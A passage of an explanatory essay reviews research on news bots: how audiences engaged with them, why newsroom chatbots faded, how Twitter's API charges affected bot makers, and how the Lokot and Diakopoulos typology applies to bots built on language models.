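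The experiments tested labels on headlines, not accounts, so they do not directly contradict Twitter's research. But Altay and Gilardi traced the distrust to an assumption that AI had written the whole item with no human supervision. A reader could easily assume the same of an account marked "Automated". For @TCEurope that would be wrong, because journalists wrote the articles and the program only posted them. An owner could prevent the misunderstanding by adding a line to the profile, such as "posts every new article from TechCrunch Europe, unedited".

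## What happened when news bots met audiences, newsrooms and platforms

Lokot and Diakopoulos examined what news bots posted, but not how people used the posts. The American Press Institute suggested comparing news streams chosen by bots with streams chosen by hand to learn the strengths and limits of each. Diakopoulos separately studied whether people would respond to a bot that spoke to them directly.

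### A bot that replied to readers

Diakopoulos designed the Twitter bot AnecbotalNYT to show readers' comments from the *New York Times* website to people who might never look at them. The bot found tweets that linked to a *Times* article, downloaded all the comments on that article, and scored each one on measures such as its length, its readability and whether it described a personal experience. It ranked the comments by a weighted total of these scores, picked one likely to contain a personal story, and tweeted it at the person who shared the article.

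In terms of the design space, the bot took its input from tweets and a website, and it curated and responded. Choosing the weights was an editorial decision, because they affected which comments the bot favoured. A heavier weight on length, for example, would have favoured people who write long comments. None of the measures Diakopoulos names tests whether a story is true.

In April 2017 the bot sent 1,191 tweets, and Twitter users retweeted, liked or replied to 57 per cent of them, or about 680. The people the bot had addressed wrote 88 per cent of the replies, and other users wrote the rest. One tweet shared a comment on an article about Cassandra Butts, an Obama-era appointee who died while waiting for the Senate to confirm her. The comment expressed what many liberals already felt. The tweet drew 124 retweets and 291 likes, and 5,374 people clicked to read the full comment.

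A rate of 57 per cent is impressive for an account that openly presented itself as a bot, but a single like counted as engagement. People also tend to notice tweets addressed to them, and everyone the bot contacted had just shared the article in question. Testing whether the ranking helped would require sending some users a randomly chosen comment and comparing the responses.

Gómez-Zará and Diakopoulos (2020) later analysed the responses qualitatively. Some users ignored the bot, others discussed the comment it had selected, and others addressed the bot itself. The replies included opinions, personal experiences, facts, counter-arguments and displays of emotion, and some linked to videos or articles that contradicted the comment. The bot could not continue the arguments it started, and the commenter, who had written on a different website, would probably never see the replies.

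A reply to a bot also does not show that the user's habits have changed. *Incentivizing News Consumption on Social Media Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that measured habits directly. For two weeks, bots using the language model GPT-2 replied to Twitter users interested in sports, entertainment and lifestyle, encouraging them to follow credible news accounts and visit the relevant pages of news websites. The sample contained 28,457 US users.

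The treated users followed slightly more news accounts, and those contacted by "female" bots also liked more posts from news organisations, but overall changes in news and political engagement were minimal. These results are compatible with those for AnecbotalNYT, whose audience already read the *Times* or at least shared it. Together, they suggest that bots are better at giving interested people something to talk about than at getting uninterested people to follow the news.

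### Did @NYTAnon change the *New York Times*?

John Emerson wanted @NYTAnon to pressure the *Times* to be stricter about anonymous sources. Such sources sometimes need protection, but readers cannot judge the reliability of someone they cannot identify. The bot searched every article the newspaper published for 170 phrases that suggest anonymous sourcing, such as "sources say", "military officials said" and "requested anonymity". When it found one, it tweeted an image of the passage so followers could see the context.

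The bot started debates among journalists on Twitter, as Diakopoulos noted for the European Journalism Observatory. Margaret Sullivan, who was then the newspaper's public editor and examined its conduct on behalf of readers, also wrote about the bot on her blog. Emerson still did not know whether it had "made reporters think twice about anything".

Diakopoulos measured the share of *Times* news articles that contained any of the 170 phrases before and after the bot's launch. The share fell by perhaps as much as 15 per cent in the first three months and then rose again. If that is a relative change, a starting share of 20 per cent, for example, would have fallen to about 17 per cent. Diakopoulos saw no clear signal in this.

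A change of that size could easily have another cause. Reporters rely on anonymous officials more when they cover wars and intelligence agencies than when they cover elections or sport, so a quarter with less national security news would lower the share even if the bot had no effect. The phrases are also an imperfect measure, because an article that uses "military officials said" may name the officials two paragraphs later, and a reporter can hide a source behind wording that is not on the list. The later rise could mean that a real effect wore off, but ordinary fluctuation would explain it equally well. Data from a similar newspaper that no bot monitored would have helped to separate these explanations.

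Phil Corbett, the associate managing editor for standards at the *Times*, told Diakopoulos that the newspaper had not detected "any major shift" in that period, though he could not rule one out. He doubted that the bot had mattered, because he did not think people had paid it much attention. He thought Sullivan and other public editors were more likely to have made a difference by raising the issue from time to time.

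The bot may still have had an indirect effect, since it had prompted at least one of Sullivan's posts. Diakopoulos concluded that bots may not generate enough public pressure by themselves and that designers should try to get other media to amplify what a bot exposes. If he is right, a few influential followers matter more to an accountability bot than a large audience.

A bot that reported news instead of criticising it provides stronger evidence that bots have public value. Quartz, a business news site, built @actual_ransom to monitor the Bitcoin wallets of hackers who had locked people's computers and demanded a ransom. According to Diakopoulos, the bot was the first to report that the hackers had begun to withdraw the money. That claim is much easier to check than a claim that a bot changed reporters' habits.

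### Newsrooms and the chatbot

Around 2016, news organisations turned their attention from Twitter feeds to chatbots, programs that simulate a conversation with the user, often inside a private messaging service. One of the more successful was the newsbot that the Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC), a public broadcaster, launched on Facebook Messenger in 2016. It had about 600,000 users by the time Ford and Hutchinson (2019) described it in *Newsbots that mediate journalist and audience relationships*.

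Users chose their topics and when they wanted a summary, which normally contained three stories. In September 2017, for instance, the bot reported that the United Nations had imposed new sanctions on North Korea, but weaker ones than the United States had wanted. The user could press a button marked "How so?" to read that the Americans had sought an oil embargo but got a cap on crude oil exports. Journalists had written both the question and the answer in advance.

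The bot did badly when users typed their own questions. After it sent Ford and Hutchinson a headline about Justin Timberlake, they asked it who he was. It offered to search the news and returned a story about him from that morning.

Craig McCosker, who led the project, said the conversational format took far more work than sending out ordinary headlines. His team also had to choose a personality for the bot, and they dropped a robot icon and a "news robot" manner as too constraining. Many young people liked the emojis and chatty tone, but older users found the style trivial and condescending. The team made the style more moderate, then wondered whether it had become less appealing to young people.

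The users Ford and Hutchinson quote found the bot unpretentious, optimistic and helpful. Some did not normally watch or read the news, and one felt "less overwhelmed" when the summaries arrived. Ford and Hutchinson conclude that the bot connected the ABC with people who had disliked both news and journalists.

The evidence supports this for some users, but it is hard to say how many. ABC staff supplied the feedback, including 120 comments selected from about 8,000 pieces. People who answer a survey about a bot have also usually kept using it. Ford and Hutchinson had 101 explanations from people who had removed the bot, but they based the traits they describe on users who enjoyed it. The BBC, which launched nearly a dozen newsbots, also hoped to reach young people. *Algorithms, Automation, and News*, the introduction to the journal issue containing Ford and Hutchinson's article, notes that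 there was still very little solid evidence that such efforts succeeded.

Most news organisations did not persist as long as the ABC. In *Failure to Launch*, Belair-Gagnon, Lewis and Agur (2020) counted three articles about newsbots in the journalism trade press from 2015, 50 from 2016 and 35 from 2017. Between August and November 2017, as the excitement was fading, they interviewed 16 people at 12 news organisations in English-speaking countries. All 16 worked in units dedicated to experimenting with new technology.

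Their explanation is based on "institutional logics", the goals, values and rules that people in an organisation take for granted. The innovation staff wanted to experiment, reach new audiences and save labour, while journalists wanted to protect their routines, story formats and control over their own work. Chatbots did not fit the usual formats, and reporters found it difficult to follow up stories through them, so the bots remained an extra.

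Cost may explain as much as culture does. The interviewees said a first version was simple to build, which misled managers into expecting the rest to be cheap too. The bot then needed journalists or programmers to write for it and monitor it, often full time. Teams therefore preferred short projects, such as a bot for a political convention, to bots that covered a subject for years. In 2017, the German broadcaster Westdeutscher Rundfunk ran a bot for 30 days that let users chat on Facebook Messenger with simulations of three dairy cows from different types of farm. The simulations were based on reporters' work and on sensors that tracked the cows' health and milk.

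Cost also explains why the bots in Lokot and Diakopoulos's sample were much easier to keep going. @TCEurope cost almost nothing to run because TechCrunch's journalists were writing the articles anyway, while a chatbot like the ABC's required someone to rewrite the news as dialogue.

Belair-Gagnon and colleagues did not interview the journalists who supposedly resisted, so their account of the clash comes from one side, and 16 interviews cannot show how common the clash was. The researchers noticed that innovation staff at digital-only organisations seemed more involved in daily journalism, which suggests that the problem lay partly in how older newsrooms were organised. Chatbots also failed outside the English-speaking world. Experts interviewed about unsuccessful innovations in the Spanish news media singled out chatbots and early paywalls. Arafat and Cooper (2025), in *Examining News Innovation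 Narratives, Practices and Institutional Logics*, have since applied the same idea of competing logics to generative AI in Egyptian newsrooms, because earlier research had focused on large Western organisations.

### Living on someone else's platform

The ABC's bot depended on Facebook to carry its messages and on Chatfuel's software to run the conversation. Ford and Hutchinson worried about who owned the users' data and whether a public broadcaster could remain accountable for a service that relied on private companies. A bot on Twitter faced the simpler danger that the company could cut off its access.

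Twitter routinely removed spam bots under its terms of use. Writing early on for the European Journalism Observatory, Diakopoulos pointed out that it could use the same terms against a more worthwhile account. He asked what would happen when a company decided to shut down a news bot "that it disagrees with".

In December 2022, less than two months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company suspended @ElonJet, an automated account that used public data to post the movements of his private jet. The account worked much like @GVA_Watcher, the bot that reports dictators' planes at Geneva. Twitter cited safety as the reason for the suspension and banned posts that reveal a person's live location.

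Twitter's decision to end free access to its API affected far more bots and had nothing to do with their content. At the start of February 2023, the company gave developers about a week's notice that free access would end on 9 February and that "a paid basic tier" would replace it (SiliconANGLE, *Twitter is closing free access to its API starting Feb. 9*, 2023). According to Poynter (2023), Twitter told developers, researchers and fact-checkers almost nothing beyond a few tweets, which left them with more questions than answers.

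Even a modest fee matters when a bot earns nothing. Fast Company Middle East reported that most useful bots were side projects, and some makers immediately said they might have to shut theirs down. The bots at risk included those that tracked whom elected officials followed and unfollowed. Diakopoulos cites @TrumpsAlert, which did this for Donald Trump, his family and his inner circle, as an example of a bot that monitors public life.

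How much the loss of access affected a bot depended largely on its input. A bot that posts newspaper headlines only has to send posts to Twitter, while one that selects other people's tweets also has to read them constantly and in bulk. The developer mackuba (2023) ran a bot of the second kind, which had been retweeting selected tweets by programmers who use the Ruby language since 2013, mostly unattended. For another project, mackuba worked around the loss of access with a tool that extracts tweets from the data Twitter's website sends to a browser, but someone has to start the recording by hand. The bot needed to fetch its timeline automatically at regular intervals, so mackuba shut it down.

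Several bots from Lokot and Diakopoulos's study could not simply move to another network because they depended on material from Twitter. For example, @yourrepsonguns and @clearcongress worked with politicians' tweets, and AnecbotalNYT had to find people who were sharing articles.

@NYT_first_said could move to another platform because it used Twitter only to publish. Max Bittker created the bot in 2017 to post every word that the *New York Times* prints for the first time. Its program checks the newspaper's website hourly and compares the words with an archive that goes back to 1851. It skips any word with a capital letter, which removes most names.

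The bot began posting on botsin.space, a Mastodon server for bots, in December 2022 and stopped posting on Twitter in July 2023. It began posting there two months before the API announcement, so the new charges cannot be the whole reason for the move. Botsin.space later closed, and the bot's account there ended in early 2025. The bot is still active on Bluesky.

The bot's followers did not move with it automatically. A single tweet in January 2018 had raised its following from 300 to 30,000, after the *Times* printed a vulgar word that Trump had used about other countries. A bot that changes networks has to build an audience again, perhaps more than once. Moving from a company's platform to a small independent server removed the risk of a new pricing policy but added the risk that the server's operator would stop running it.

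### What later researchers cite the paper for

Much of the research that cites Lokot and Diakopoulos uses the article for a single point. In the literature on manipulation, it is cited to show that harmless bots exist. In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research*, Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023) cite it for bots that aggregate news and are useful to their followers. They define bots by automation alone, because a bot's intent is harder to judge objectively.

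How researchers should count news bots depends partly on how they define a bot. Cresci and colleagues insist that anyone evaluating a detection tool should use the definition the tool was built for, or be clear about the difference. If a tool that looks for automation flags @North_GA, it is correct, but a researcher who then reports the account as part of a campaign to manipulate voters is wrong.

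Other researchers cite the article for its list of news bots' purposes. *On Controlled Change* cites it when saying that newsbots are now more sophisticated than programs that only collect data, since they can also offer opinions, entertain and investigate. The "now" is slightly misleading, because @cybercyber and @DrunkBuzzfeed were already offering opinions and entertaining by 2015.

Studies of chatbots treat the article as a description of an earlier generation of bots. Ford and Hutchinson quote its definition of news bots and argue that chatbots call for a new one. They see the ABC's bot as distinctive for how and when it delivers news, rather than for the subject or place it covers.

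Their argument is strongest against the output categories, which don't cover tone, timing or private channels. It is weaker against the typology as a whole, which already included replies as an input and responding as an algorithm. @BBCWeatherBot was also answering questions before the ABC's bot existed. Belair-Gagnon and colleagues, who also wrote about chatbots, kept the four dimensions and presented them as things a news organisation might consider when designing a chatbot.

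### Bots that write with language models

The *New York Times* now has a tool that fits the typology surprisingly well, although it posts nothing in public. Willison (2026) quotes the journalist Andrew Deck's description of the "Manosphere Report", which uses language models to transcribe and summarise new episodes of dozens of podcasts and emails the results to the newspaper's journalists. These emails gave them one of the first signs that conservative media were turning against the administration.

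Podcasts normally reach listeners through RSS feeds, so even the input is familiar. The program analyses and curates, the output is topical, and the purpose is discovery. The four dimensions still describe the tool, but it is not a news bot by Lokot and Diakopoulos's definition because it has no account on a social network.

The algorithm dimension has aged worst because it puts templates and language models in the same category, "generating". In 2016 the *Washington Post* ran a Twitter bot that filled templates with Olympic scores and medal counts, according to *On Controlled Change*. An editor can read every template before the Games begin, but not everything a language model might write about the same results. The model's errors may also vary from post to post, unlike a template's.

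The same problem affects conversational bots. The *New York Times* and the organisation Smart Politics made Angry Uncle Bot, a game-like chatbot that follows simple if-then rules. *On Controlled Change* suggests that a language model could make such a bot more realistic by composing replies to fit the context. Both versions would fall under the category "responding", but only the makers of the rule-based version could list everything their bot might say.

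Readers also learn less than they used to from being told a bot's input. @Treasury_io could tweet only what was in its database and templates. A language model that summarises an article may add a detail from its training data, and readers cannot trace that detail by following a link to the article.

Human supervision, which the typology leaves out, has become a central question for newsrooms. For *On Controlled Change*, Dodds and colleagues interviewed 13 journalists, editors and innovation managers in the Netherlands. They found that journalists tried to keep control of AI by writing guidelines, experimenting to see whether they needed a tool, and assessing its limits. A summary checked by an editor and one published unchecked could have the same classification on all four of the typology's dimensions, although European law treats them differently.

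A language model also makes it easy to give a bot a personality. The ABC's journalists had to write their bot's personality line by line, while the GPT-2 bots that encouraged people to follow the news composed replies to thousands of strangers and posed as men or women. The typology doesn't cover impersonation, which matters more for such accounts than it did for a feed of headlines.
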